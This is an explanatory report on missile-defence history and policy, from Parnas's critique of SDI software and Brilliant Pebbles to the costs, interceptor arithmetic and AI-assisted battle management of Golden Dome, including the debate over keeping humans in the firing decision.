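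Parnas began by explaining how software differs from other engineering. Adding slightly more weight to a bridge slightly increases the strain, so engineers can test a few loads and learn a lot about how it handles those in between. A program can be in an enormous number of states, and a tiny change in its input can produce a completely different result. Programmers therefore make software reliable by releasing it, finding the mistakes and fixing them. Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of army trucks in Vietnam, and programmers who flew out to Navy ships by helicopter.

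Missile defence would rule out most of this:

- Programmers have to make assumptions about the targets, but the Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys on the day of battle.
- An attack would destroy some of the computers, sensors and radio links, and nobody could predict which. Software copes well with damage when failures are rare, independent and familiar from experience.
- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a war.
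- The battle would be over before anyone could correct the program.
- The computers would have to meet strict deadlines without anyone knowing the heaviest load they would face.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to believe the software would work, though he did not claim it was bound to fail. Without such a reason, American leaders could not safely give up their nuclear weapons.

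David Parnas expected little help from AI. Popular AI programs of the time followed rules of thumb taken from human experts, and programmers added a new rule whenever the old ones failed. This made the programs hard to understand and even harder to predict. Some tasks also had no experts to learn from, since no human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in space. Machine learning does not need rules from experts, but it would need examples of the other side's decoys, which are kept secret until an attack.

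Some people saw more promise in mathematical proof. A July 1985 draft, *Computing for SDI*, filed under the initials of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objects that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines, but engineers have since verified much larger ones. His other objection has held up better. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the people who write the specification may be wrong about the enemy.

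### The Eastport panel's reply

The remaining panel members reported in December 1985 that the necessary technology could be ready within several years. They accepted much of what Parnas had said, including that software of this size would certainly contain errors, that no full-scale test was possible short of war, and that neither AI nor mathematical proof would solve the problem alone. They criticized the contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating battle management as an extra that would cost less than 5% of the total.

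The panel proposed making the parts of the system depend less on one another. The contractors had assumed that all the weapons would share a central record of every object in the sky. The panel preferred small "battle groups" of satellites that could fight largely on their own, under a central authority that gave general orders. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the panel found that closer coordination would improve performance by only about 20%. Looser coordination would also make an error in one group less likely to disable the others, and it would let engineers test a few satellites and estimate how the whole system would perform. Supporters of SDI made a similar case for many small computers with separate software, as in the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*.

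The Eastport members compared their design with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody had tested in a full-scale war either. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of such missiles to work, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's. The panel also proposed running simulated attacks through the satellites while they were in orbit.

This is a good answer to Parnas's points about size and battle damage, but a weaker one to his point about unknown targets. Suppose an interceptor works 80% of the time and the defence fires two at each missile. If their failures are independent, 4% of the missiles get through. But if the Soviet Union has found a decoy that fools the program, it will fool every copy, however many interceptors the defence fires. Tests against familiar targets would not reveal the flaw. Using several different programs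 might help, unless their designers had all made the same wrong guess.

The two sides also used different standards. Parnas asked whether the system could meet Reagan's stated goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and it thought a later version would be good enough if Soviet planners could not be sure that an attack would succeed. A shield that stopped half the missiles might meet the panel's standard but would fall far short of Reagan's. By Reagan's standard, Parnas had the better argument. He later debated Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport panel, in public, and Bowyer (2002) turned their debate into teaching material on safety-critical software.

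### Brilliant Pebbles

The Pentagon's first detailed plan, approved in 1987, called for several hundred large satellites, or "garages", each holding about ten interceptors. One Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy a garage and everything in it. A later version moved much of the control to 18 tracking satellites, which the programme's director called "fat, juicy targets".

Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggested getting rid of the garages and central controllers. His "Brilliant Pebbles" would be thousands of small interceptors orbiting separately, each with its own sensors, computer and battle plan. A protective "life jacket" would supply each one with power and communications until an attack. Once a human had authorised the defence to fire, each Pebble would shed its life jacket, find a missile, coordinate with nearby Pebbles to determine which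 would attack it, and steer into its path. A human would be in the loop for the decision to start fighting, but would not approve individual targets.

The argument for this much autonomy was reasonable. The boost phase was too short for people to assign targets one by one, and, as the Eastport panel noted, weapons of this kind could not damage anything on the ground. If sunlight on clouds fooled a Pebble, the United States would lose an interceptor, whereas a false alarm in Oko might have contributed to a nuclear war. The danger was greater if a Pebble hit a rocket on a peaceful mission, or if the Soviet Union interpreted an attack on one of its rockets as the start of a war.

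The JASON group, a body of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the idea in 1989 and found no obvious technical obstacle. They thought that independent Pebbles would choose targets less efficiently, but that buying more of them would probably cost less than building and protecting a central controller. They also warned that countermeasures could be serious. Charles Infosino, who oversaw the programme, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *'Brilliant Pebbles' a Last Hope?*, "so what if we lose a few?", since thousands would be in orbit. That is reasonable for random breakdowns, but a mistake in the software they share could affect all of them at once.

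The planned number of Pebbles changed several times. Wood thought about 7,000 would be enough, or 100,000 in the worst case. SDI officials spoke of 5,000 to 10,000 in 1989, and Military Periscope, a weapons reference service, lists about 4,600. After the Cold War, the Pentagon based its estimates on 1,000, which would protect against a small or accidental attack.

### Nitze's test

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set two conditions for deploying any missile defence. It had to survive an attack on itself, and it had to be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that extra defence must cost less than the extra offence needed to defeat it. If defence cost more, the Soviet Union could build more missiles and the United States would have to outspend it to keep up.

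Whether Brilliant Pebbles passed depended on how many interceptors the United States needed in orbit for each one within reach of the launch site. An interceptor's reach is roughly its speed multiplied by the time it has, from its release until the missile's engines stop or, at the latest, until most of the warheads have separated. In a 1990 paper, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, two supporters of the programme, allowed 600 seconds from the launch of a Soviet SS-18 to the release of its last warhead. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculated that the SS-18's engines burned for only 245 to 264 seconds and that most of its warheads would have been released within another 100 seconds.

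The table applies these times to an interceptor that flies at 6 km per second and needs 30 seconds to detect the launch and start moving. It assumes the interceptors are spread evenly around the Earth and all the missiles are launched from one place.

| Missile | Time after launch | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors in orbit for each one in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18, as assumed in 1990 | 600 seconds | 3,420 km | 14 |
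| SS-18, until most warheads separate | 355 seconds | 1,950 km | 43 |
| SS-18, until its engines stop | 255 seconds | 1,350 km | 89 |
| Topol, a newer Soviet missile | 186 seconds | 936 km | 185 |

Even these figures overstate the defence's capability. Stein and colleagues report that interceptor technology in 1987 could achieve only about 1 km per second, with 2 km per second as the next goal.

Suppose each extra Soviet missile required 40 more Pebbles. Wood hoped to build them for $100,000 each, so 40 would cost $4 million, much less than a large missile. At the $500,000 each that officials mentioned in 1989, 40 would cost $20 million, and the comparison would be close. But Henry Cooper, who ran SDI from 1990, later recalled an estimate of $11 billion for 1,000 Pebbles, including launches, replacements and 20 years of operation. That is an average of $11 million each, or $440 million for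 40. Extra Pebbles would cost less than this average, because the total included fixed costs. Still, the price would probably have had to fall about tenfold to compete with a missile costing tens of millions.

### Why Brilliant Pebbles ended

The managers were in a hurry. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991) warned that the Pentagon would pay contractors to improve the design before Livermore had shown that it worked. Estimates of how well the Pebbles would perform came from simulations of 40 attacks, and GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) pointed out that the simulations relied on many unproven assumptions.

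Flight tests provided little evidence about whether the assumptions were right. In August 1990 a faulty explosive bolt cut off the data from the first test after 81 seconds. In the third test, in October 1992, the booster rocket began to break up and safety officers destroyed it. Its 30 kg interceptor was meant to pass within ten metres of a target, not to hit it. Wood had proposed an interceptor weighing 1.5 to 2.5 kg. Both failures were in the launch equipment, so they are not evidence of bad software in the interceptor.

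The programme ended for political reasons, before anyone could find out whether Parnas or the Eastport panel was right. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and weapons in orbit would have broken the ABM Treaty, which Democrats in Congress wanted to keep. In 1991 Congress left Brilliant Pebbles out of its initial plan for a national missile defence. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, then accused Cooper of spending heavily on it anyway, and Congress cut its funding. President Clinton's administration turned the project into general research and ended it on 1 December 1993.

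### How the Soviet Union responded

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party leadership. Soviet leaders condemned the plan at once, seeing it as an attempt to weaken their ability to retaliate. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov was calmer and concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

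The Soviet defence industry still used SDI to get money for its own programmes, as the US Air Force had done with the Soviet missile programme during the missile gap. In July 1985 it won approval for two huge programmes covering missile defences, lasers and anti-satellite weapons. Much of this was old work under a new name. The industry also included the Mir space station, probably to secure the station's funding.

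One of these projects was clearly rushed. Engineers had worked since 1976 on Skif, a laser satellite meant to attack other satellites, but they had no suitable laser. The government still ordered them to fly a spacecraft in 1986, even if only a mock-up. This craft, Skif-DM, is better known as Polyus. By the time it was ready, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was campaigning against weapons in space, and officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the new Energiya rocket worked, but a software error in the spacecraft's guidance system kept it from reaching orbit. The craft had no working weapon, and nothing in Podvig's account shows that the rush caused the error.

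The Soviet Union then turned to cheaper ways of defeating an American shield. Engineers studied faster-burning engines, heat-absorbing coatings, manoeuvring warheads, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. One design replaced an SS-18's second stage with eight small ones, so that a single missile became eight targets while still climbing. Another programme would have put anti-satellite interceptors on ordinary missiles in silos, perhaps as many as 100. The government built few of these, because most were plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. But they gave Soviet leaders confidence that they could cope with SDI if they had to.

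### Reykjavik and the end of the Cold War

Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986. Neither country knew how to build the weapons SDI called for, but Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal.

Some Americans credit SDI with helping to win the Cold War. The strongest version of this claim is that the Soviet Union realised it could not afford a new technological race and had to make concessions. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports a milder claim by Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, that the programme played some role. SDI clearly worried Soviet leaders, who made it a central issue at two summits.

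Podvig's documents do not support the stronger claim. The Soviet Union returned to arms talks in 1985 without significantly changing its positions. Its response to SDI consisted mainly of existing projects and paper studies, so the response probably added little to the economic burden. Shifting money from the military to civilians became a prominent concern in internal discussions only around 1988. By then the Soviet Union had stopped insisting on limits to SDI and had signed the December 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Podvig concludes that SDI made disarmament harder because it strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted to keep competing.

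Kataev's papers are better evidence of what the defence industry planned than of what Gorbachev privately feared, so they cannot rule out that SDI added to a general sense of falling behind. But if SDI had forced the Soviet Union to give in, there should be evidence of a costly effort to match it or of concessions made to stop it. The Soviet Union offered large cuts at Reykjavik but withdrew them when Reagan refused to limit SDI, and it signed the INF Treaty a year later while SDI continued.

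In December 2001, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, mainly to build defences against smaller powers such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002 and removed the legal barrier to interceptors in orbit, which the United States now plans to deploy under Golden Dome. The United States and Russia still cut their deployed warheads over the next decade, so the loss of the treaty did not immediately cause the build-up it was meant to prevent. But Russia did return to its old countermeasures. In February 2004 it tested a gliding warhead from Albatros, a 1987 Soviet project, and presented it as an answer to the new American defences.

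## Golden Dome: interceptors in orbit and AI-run battle management

Golden Dome is an American plan to protect the whole country from missiles of every kind, including cruise missiles and those carrying nuclear warheads. It revives the main idea of Brilliant Pebbles, which was to put weapons in orbit that would hit enemy missiles in the boost phase. AI would help connect those weapons to sensors and to other interceptors on land, at sea and in the air. So far the United States has tested some of the software and components, but it has not put an interceptor into orbit.

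### From the order to the prize competition

On 27 January 2025, a week into his second term, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a defence against attacks by major powers as well as by "rogue" states such as North Korea. The order required interceptors in space. In May he said the system would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years, before he left office, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force runs the programme.

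Guetlein's office keeps the design secret. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*, he explains that hackers began attacking the programme's contractors two days after the Senate confirmed him in July 2025. Slides leaked from a meeting with industry the following month give some idea of the parts. The interceptors in orbit would be new, but according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), most of the work would be connecting radars, satellites and ground-based missiles that already exist or are in development, using a "glue layer" of command-and-control software.

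In late 2025 and early 2026, the Space Force signed twenty agreements, worth up to $3.2 billion in total, with twelve companies to develop space-based interceptors. Space Systems Command's *Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* lists eleven of the companies. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) identifies the twelfth as SpaceX.

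The companies compete for prizes in four stages. All twelve had passed the first, a set of ground tests, by August 2026. In the second, they must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, with flights starting in 2027. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first to do so will get another $40 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Space Force wants to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028.

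The plan has become more modest since the order. In April 2026 Guetlein told Congress that the United States would not build space-based boost-phase interceptors if they were too expensive to deploy in large numbers. In September he divided the programme into two stages. The first, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to stop an attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, would rely on newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

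Funding is also uncertain. Congress provided about $24 billion in 2025, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in orbit. The administration asked for roughly $18 billion more for 2027, nearly all of it in a separate bill. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggested that bill was unlikely to pass. In November the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money already committed from 2026 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

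### Why the cost estimates differ so much

The government's estimate is less than a sixth of the one from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress. The highest figure in the table comes from Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

| Who made the estimate | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | A complete system within three years |
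| Guetlein, March 2026 | $185 billion | The Pentagon's secret design, over 10 years |
| CBO, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | A system that would do roughly what the order asks, over 20 years |
| Harrison | up to $3.6 trillion | An expansive system, over 20 years |

An even higher estimate, from an analysis cited in Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026), is that a robust set of boost-phase interceptors alone would cost more than $6 trillion.

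Guetlein says that outsiders take the cost of an older system and "multiply it out", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on the design, so CBO had to assume one. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO as explaining that its estimate exceeds the Pentagon's $185 billion because the Pentagon must be planning a smaller system, or expects other budgets to pay for part of it, or both. The two estimates may therefore each be reasonable for different systems, in which case $185 billion would not pay for the one Trump ordered.

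A constellation of 7,800 interceptors in orbit would account for $743 billion, more than 60% of CBO's total. It could engage only ten intercontinental missiles launched at about the same time. The interceptors would cost an average of $22 million each and last about five years, because thin air at 300 to 500 km would gradually drag them down. The United States would need about 30,000 over 20 years to keep 7,800 in orbit.

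By these figures, the constellation fails Paul Nitze's test for missile defences, that extra defence must cost less than the extra offence needed to beat it. The constellation has 780 interceptors for every missile it can engage, so countering one more missile launched from the same area would cost about $17 billion, not counting replacements. Countering missiles launched from widely separated places would cost less, because different interceptors would be in range of each, but no plausible saving would bring the cost down to the price of one missile.

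### One engagement from launch to intercept

To detect a nuclear missile launched at the United States, satellites look for the heat of its engines, but clouds can hide the flame until the missile has climbed about 7 km. Stein and colleagues cite a 2003 American Physical Society study, which found that the climb takes about 30 seconds for a solid-fuelled missile and 45 for a slower liquid-fuelled one. The Pentagon's slides describe AI as a way to speed up detection and tracking. AI can reduce the time needed to interpret the data, but it cannot help a satellite detect a flame hidden by clouds.

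Software must then work out what the rocket is and where it is going. The 2003 study allowed another 15 to 20 seconds for this. A rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile at first, and a large attack might involve hundreds of missiles at once. One person at the industry meeting told Defense One that AI could sort through that many "much, much faster than a human can".

Next, the battle-management system has to choose an interceptor. One in range now may be out of range a few minutes later, and another may be better used against a second missile. The AI would compare the options and recommend one, or select one itself. If there are more missiles than interceptors in range, the software will follow a rule for which missiles to leave alone. An article in The Space Review points out that Golden Dome will contain such rules whether or not anyone debates them. Choosing whether to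 protect a city or a missile base first is a political decision that the officer on duty will have no time to make.

The chosen interceptor then fires its engine, receives updates on the missile's path and steers into it. It usually has to hit at least several seconds before the missile's engines stop. A later hit might wreck the rocket but leave the warhead intact. Stein and colleagues warn that the warhead could then fall short of its target and explode in an allied country. A second interceptor would usually follow in case the first missed.

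### Who would approve the shot

Officials have described the AI mainly as a decision aid. Holmes said it would "help to rapidly present options to decision-makers", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome 'affordability' hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*. That implies a person still chooses, but it is unclear whether they would approve each shot or only authorise the defence to start firing, as with Brilliant Pebbles. The Pentagon's slides included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials gave no details of what it would mean in practice.

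Contractors have been blunter about reducing the human role. Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the twelve companies, wants to move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cut a crew of about a dozen to two. His colleague Patrick Biltgen called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said a fully automatic mode might be necessary in some scenarios, according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon's Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025). Booz Allen sells this kind of software, so their remarks show what the industry is offering, not what the Pentagon has accepted.

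Besides speed, another motive for automation is reducing the number of staff, which would exist even without a Chinese or Russian rival. Holmes expects automation to do this, and Frank Lozano, the Army general in charge of buying missiles, wants "more autonomously operated systems" for the same reason, according to GovConWire's *Golden Dome Update* (2026).

Golden Dome might also give people more time to decide. A speaker on a panel with Guetlein, in the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland*, said that the president needs "more time and more options" in a missile attack. A president who expected a shield to stop one or two missiles could wait to learn who had fired them before deciding whether to retaliate. The shield might therefore slow the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though a person or a machine would have to fire the interceptors within seconds.

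### The arithmetic of 30 seconds

A short calculation shows why waiting for a human decision is such a disadvantage in the boost phase. It assumes that the missile's engines burn for three minutes and that sensors take the first minute to find it and work out its course. The interceptors are 500 km up, spread evenly around the Earth, and fly at 6 km per second. For simplicity, the calculation ignores the time they need to accelerate and the difference in height between them and the missile.

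If an interceptor leaves at once, it has 120 seconds to fly and, at 6 km per second, can reach 720 km. It covers a circle of π × 720², or about 1.63 million square km. A sphere 500 km above the Earth has a radius of about 6,870 km and an area of 4π × 6,870², or about 593 million square km. Dividing the second area by the first, the United States would need about 365 interceptors to keep one in range of the launch site.

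If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor loses a quarter of its flight time and has only 90 seconds left. Its reach falls to 540 km, and the constellation must grow by almost 80%, to about 650 interceptors.

The number of interceptors needed grows so quickly because each one covers a circle whose radius is proportional to its flight time. Halving the flight time halves the radius and quarters the area, so the defence needs four times as many interceptors. If R is the distance from the centre of the Earth to the interceptors, v their speed and t their flight time, the number needed is 4R²/(vt)².

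The next table repeats the calculation for missiles that burn faster, still allowing a minute for the sensors.

| Missile's engines burn for | No time to decide | 15 seconds to decide | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 365 | 475 | 650 |
| 150 seconds | 650 | 930 | 1,460 |
| 120 seconds | 1,460 | 2,590 | 5,830 |

Giving a person half a minute to decide multiplies the number of interceptors needed by 1.8 against the slowest missile and by four against the fastest. A rival that builds faster-burning missiles therefore makes it more expensive to keep a person in the loop, which gives the United States a stronger reason to automate.

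All these figures are for keeping one interceptor in range. CBO assumed two shots at each of ten missiles, which requires 20 interceptors in range. By the simple calculation, that takes a total of about 7,300 interceptors if no time is spent deciding whether to fire, and about 13,000 if a person takes 30 seconds to decide. The first total is close to the 7,800 in CBO's more careful model. At $22 million each, the extra 5,700 interceptors would cost around $125 billion, and the United States would have to replace them about every five years.

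Stein and colleagues think CBO assumed that only about 15 seconds would pass between the missile's launch and the interceptor's departure. In their own model, they consider delays of 15, 30 and 45 seconds, and write that the shortest leaves "functionally no decision time". A 15-second delay would also require a breakthrough in sensors. Harrison estimates in The Cipher Brief's *Golden Dome Billion Dollar Gamble* that detecting a launch and establishing a track may take 30 seconds or more.

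Other estimates vary widely because they depend on such assumptions. To have two interceptors in range of a single missile, about 1,900 must be in orbit according to Harrison's analysis, and several thousand according to an article in Defense One (2026), which considers a missile that burns for three minutes. The simple calculation gives 730. Assuming that interceptors reach full speed instantly lowers this number, but assuming that they are spread over the whole planet raises it, because a real constellation could skip the polar regions.

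### Ways to keep a person involved

Better sensors could save as much time as removing the human. If they found the missile and worked out its course in 30 seconds instead of 60, an officer could have the other 30 to decide, without the United States buying more interceptors. The same improvement could instead allow a smaller constellation, which programme managers under pressure to cut costs may well prefer.

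Another option is to decide in advance. In a crisis, the president could authorise the system to fire at anything rising from North Korean missile bases for the next 48 hours. A human would have made the important choice with hours to think about it, and software would carry it out. This would work less well against a surprise attack, because the system would have to be on all the time. A surprise strike on US leaders is one of the two threats that Guetlein has put first. He plans to counter it with existing systems at first, but interceptors in orbit would face the same problem if they were added later.

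A system that is always on would have to avoid firing at harmless rockets. The world launches hundreds of them into orbit each year, and nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile at the United States. If the software misclassified one harmless launch in 1,000, and there were 300 a year, the system would fire at a peaceful rocket about once every three years. Launch schedules and known launch locations would help reduce the error rate. The 1983 false alarm involved the same problem, because warnings of very rare events are usually wrong. A mistake by this system would destroy a rocket, perhaps with a crew aboard, and the rocket's owner might not believe it was an accident.

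Interceptors could also attack later, when warheads are coasting through space. Michael Griffin, a former Pentagon research chief, says in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space* (2025) that about one in five interceptors in a constellation would pass through the area of the battle over a flight of 15 or 20 minutes. During the boost phase, the share is one in 365 or worse. A later attack would also give a person minutes to decide, but the warheads may by then be travelling among decoys. The Space Force asked companies for prototypes of this kind of interceptor in December 2025.

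### Cheap launch and growing threats

The physicists' doubts are mostly about scale and weight. The American Physical Society's 2003 study took 4 km per second as a reasonable speed for an interceptor in orbit, and its 2025 study made much the same judgement, according to Stein and colleagues. The 2003 study regarded anything much above 5 km per second as highly aspirational, because a faster interceptor needs a far heavier rocket. At 4 km per second, the simple calculation gives 820 interceptors instead of 365, and 1,460 instead of 650. A 2026 talk to the society, *The "Golden Dome"*, accepts the reason for putting interceptors in orbit, which is that those on land, ships and aircraft cannot reach the missiles in time from safe positions, but still describes the project as technically challenging.

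Supporters reply that the old objections date from a time when reaching orbit was expensive. The Atlantic Council argues that cheaper launches, along with better sensors, computing and AI, have made a comprehensive defence far more feasible, and that America's existing defences cannot stop the missiles Russia and China now have. Both points are largely correct. SpaceX's Starlink network has about 10,500 satellites in orbit, so a constellation of several thousand is now plausible.

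The interceptors remain expensive even when launches are cheap. CBO's 2025 estimates for senators included $116 billion to $335 billion for launches over 20 years, according to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). In its 2026 estimate, CBO assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, compared with the roughly $4,200 that SpaceX charges commercial customers today. At the lower price, launches account for less than 5% of the interceptors' $743 billion cost, so even free launches would save less than $40 billion.

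The argument depends on what an interceptor costs to build. Booz Allen Hamilton has proposed 2,000 small ones for about $25 billion, or roughly $12 million each including development. Stein and colleagues assumed $1.3 million each to be generous to the defence, although they doubt anyone could build one so cheaply. At that price, they find that about $4 billion would buy a constellation that could take two shots at each Sarmat, Russia's new missile. But most of the warheads would get through, because many interceptors would arrive after the missile had begun to release them. The physicist David Wright thinks the Booz Allen interceptors are far too light for the job. Flight tests should help settle this by showing what a working interceptor weighs.

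### Is the programme moving too fast?

The 2028 deadline seems to reflect American politics more than any rival's timetable. Trump promised a finished system before he left office. *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* (Liang, 2025) reports that Guetlein gave himself 60 days, until late September 2025, to produce an overall design. He planned to demonstrate the command-and-control software "in front of the president" in the summer of 2026. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* quotes Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, who expects a test in 2028 "just to be able to say we checked that box". An earlier Arms Control Association article cites two people familiar with the plan who thought the interceptors could manage only a demonstration under ideal conditions by then.

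Officials also cite rivals. Colonel Bryon McClain, who oversees the interceptor programme, said that adversaries were advancing rapidly and that American purchasing "must move even faster". In February 2026 General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, said that adversaries "have already put interceptors in space". The Space Force later explained that he meant anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground or aircraft, and spacecraft such as SJ-21, the Chinese satellite with a grappling arm. None of these can shoot down a missile in the boost phase. The claim recalls the missile gap, when the Air Force used an exaggerated Soviet lead to argue for its own weapons.

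The tests so far have been limited. In the first stage of the prize competition, companies moved data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrated spacecraft engines on the ground, though not all had to demonstrate the same things. The programme has also held two large software tests, one at White Sands in New Mexico in June 2026. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the vice director, said they were meant to check the software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). He added, "We want to learn where failure is." But no such test can resolve David Parnas's objection that the enemy will choose the conditions of the real battle.

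The Pentagon also wants to test faster. Its slides describe more frequent tests, and people at the industry meeting said companies would do more of their own testing and AI might help review the results. Frequent small tests can catch more mistakes than one big test, but it is risky to let a company competing for a prize decide whether its own tests were hard enough.

The clearest sign of haste is in the buying of satellites to track the missiles. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, buys satellites in batches every few years so that each batch can improve on the last. The satellites are supposed to pass data to one another by laser, because one that sees a launch may be out of contact with the ground. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO, the same auditors under a new name) found that the agency was buying later batches before it had fully demonstrated these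 links with the first. Breaking Defense reports that the GAO has also criticised the agency for underestimating the risk of technical problems, delays and extra costs in its missile-tracking programme.

Buying in batches has advantages, since a fault in a cheap satellite that lasts five years matters less than one in a huge satellite that lasts fifteen. The case for batches is weaker when the fault is in something every batch needs, such as the laser links. If they don't work, the network cannot deliver its tracks in time, however good the sensors are. The agency plans to begin offering global coverage in 2029, a year after the interceptors' demonstration. Another 30 or so tracking satellites, in higher orbits, should cover the globe by the early 2030s. The 2028 demonstration could use older sensors and a target whose launch time is known in advance, but success in that test would be little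 evidence of how the system would perform in a surprise attack.

The United States is more cautious in other parts of the programme. It pays most of the prize money only after a company passes a test, whereas the managers of Brilliant Pebbles planned to pay for design improvements before anyone had shown that the design worked. Guetlein has said he can replace any component that is late, and he has already made the boost-phase interceptors optional. Even the $1.39 billion the Pentagon requested for 2027 under "space-based interceptors" would go to a data network. So far, the United States is rushing the software and satellites it is already buying, but it has not decided to deploy the interceptors.

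### How Russia and China have responded

Russia and China condemned Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025, the response that the programme most clearly caused. Most of the weapons that could defeat Golden Dome predate it. The dates in the table come mainly from Stein and colleagues.

| Countermeasure | Evidence that it came first |
|---|---|
| Russian missiles that burn faster | Reports in 2000 on the Topol-M |
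| Russian warheads that each have their own small engine, so that one hit cannot destroy them all | Test in 2017 |
| The Sarmat, which could reach America over the South Pole | Announced by 2018 |
| Russian lasers that blind satellites | Deployed by 2019 |
| Chinese anti-satellite missiles | Test in 2007 |
| Hundreds of new Chinese missile silos | Discovered in 2021 |
| A Russian nuclear weapon for use in orbit | US officials discussed it publicly by 2024 |

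Several of these weapons are responses to earlier American missile defences, or to fear of better ones, as was the gliding warhead that Russia tested in 2004. Golden Dome is not to blame for them, but it has given their developers another argument for funding, much as SDI did for the Soviet defence industry.

Two newer developments are harder to classify as responses to Golden Dome. In September 2025 China paraded the DF-61, a missile that some analysts think carries warheads with their own engines. Its designers must have started work long before Trump's order. In February 2026 North Korea announced that it would develop "special assets" for attacking satellites. The timing fits a response to Golden Dome, but North Korea already had reason to want such weapons because American satellites have watched its missile bases for decades.

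CBO concluded that Russia and China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with the missiles they already have, although they might still build more to be sure. The United States could ease some of the fear by limiting the constellation to a size that could stop only a North Korean attack, but Chinese planners cannot assume that it would stay that small. Trump's order was aimed at China too, and the factories that built 7,800 interceptors could build more. A limited shield also looks more threatening to a country that expects to have only a few missiles left after an American first strike.

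Stein and colleagues regard faster missiles and extra warheads as fairly benign responses, because they restore a country's ability to retaliate without threatening anything in orbit. Attacking the interceptors would be more dangerous. A 1990 study at Livermore, the laboratory that designed Brilliant Pebbles, estimated that small ground-launched missiles could destroy undefended Pebbles at a fortieth of the Pebbles' cost. Real anti-satellite missiles have proved much more expensive than that study assumed, but a country would only have to clear a gap above its own launch sites and fire through it. Other interceptors would soon move in to close the gap, so the country would have to attack the satellites just before launching its missiles. American commanders who saw their interceptors being destroyed would have good reason to think that a nuclear attack was minutes away, even if the other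 side had only meant to protect its ability to retaliate.

The cheapest countermeasure would exploit the software's speed. Stein and colleagues imagine China regularly launching research rockets whose engines look like those of a real missile in infrared. A system that had to decide within 15 seconds might fire at them and gradually use up its interceptors. If the United States made the software more reluctant to fire, a real missile might get through. An officer with a minute to decide could check whether China had announced the launch.

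## Satellites that pursue other satellites, and the weapons announced in 2026

Golden Dome's interceptors have not reached orbit yet, but in September 2026 the US government said it already had a different kind of weapon there. It would not say what these weapons do. China and the United States have also been practising close-approach operations. A satellite that can find, follow and circle another may be able to inspect it, refuel it or disable it, so each country has to guess what the other is practising for.

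### How one satellite catches another

To catch another satellite ahead of it in the same orbit, a satellite has to slow down a little. This drops it into a lower orbit, where each lap takes less time, and it climbs back once it has drawn level. Speeding up instead would lift it into a higher orbit, where each lap takes longer, and it would fall further behind.

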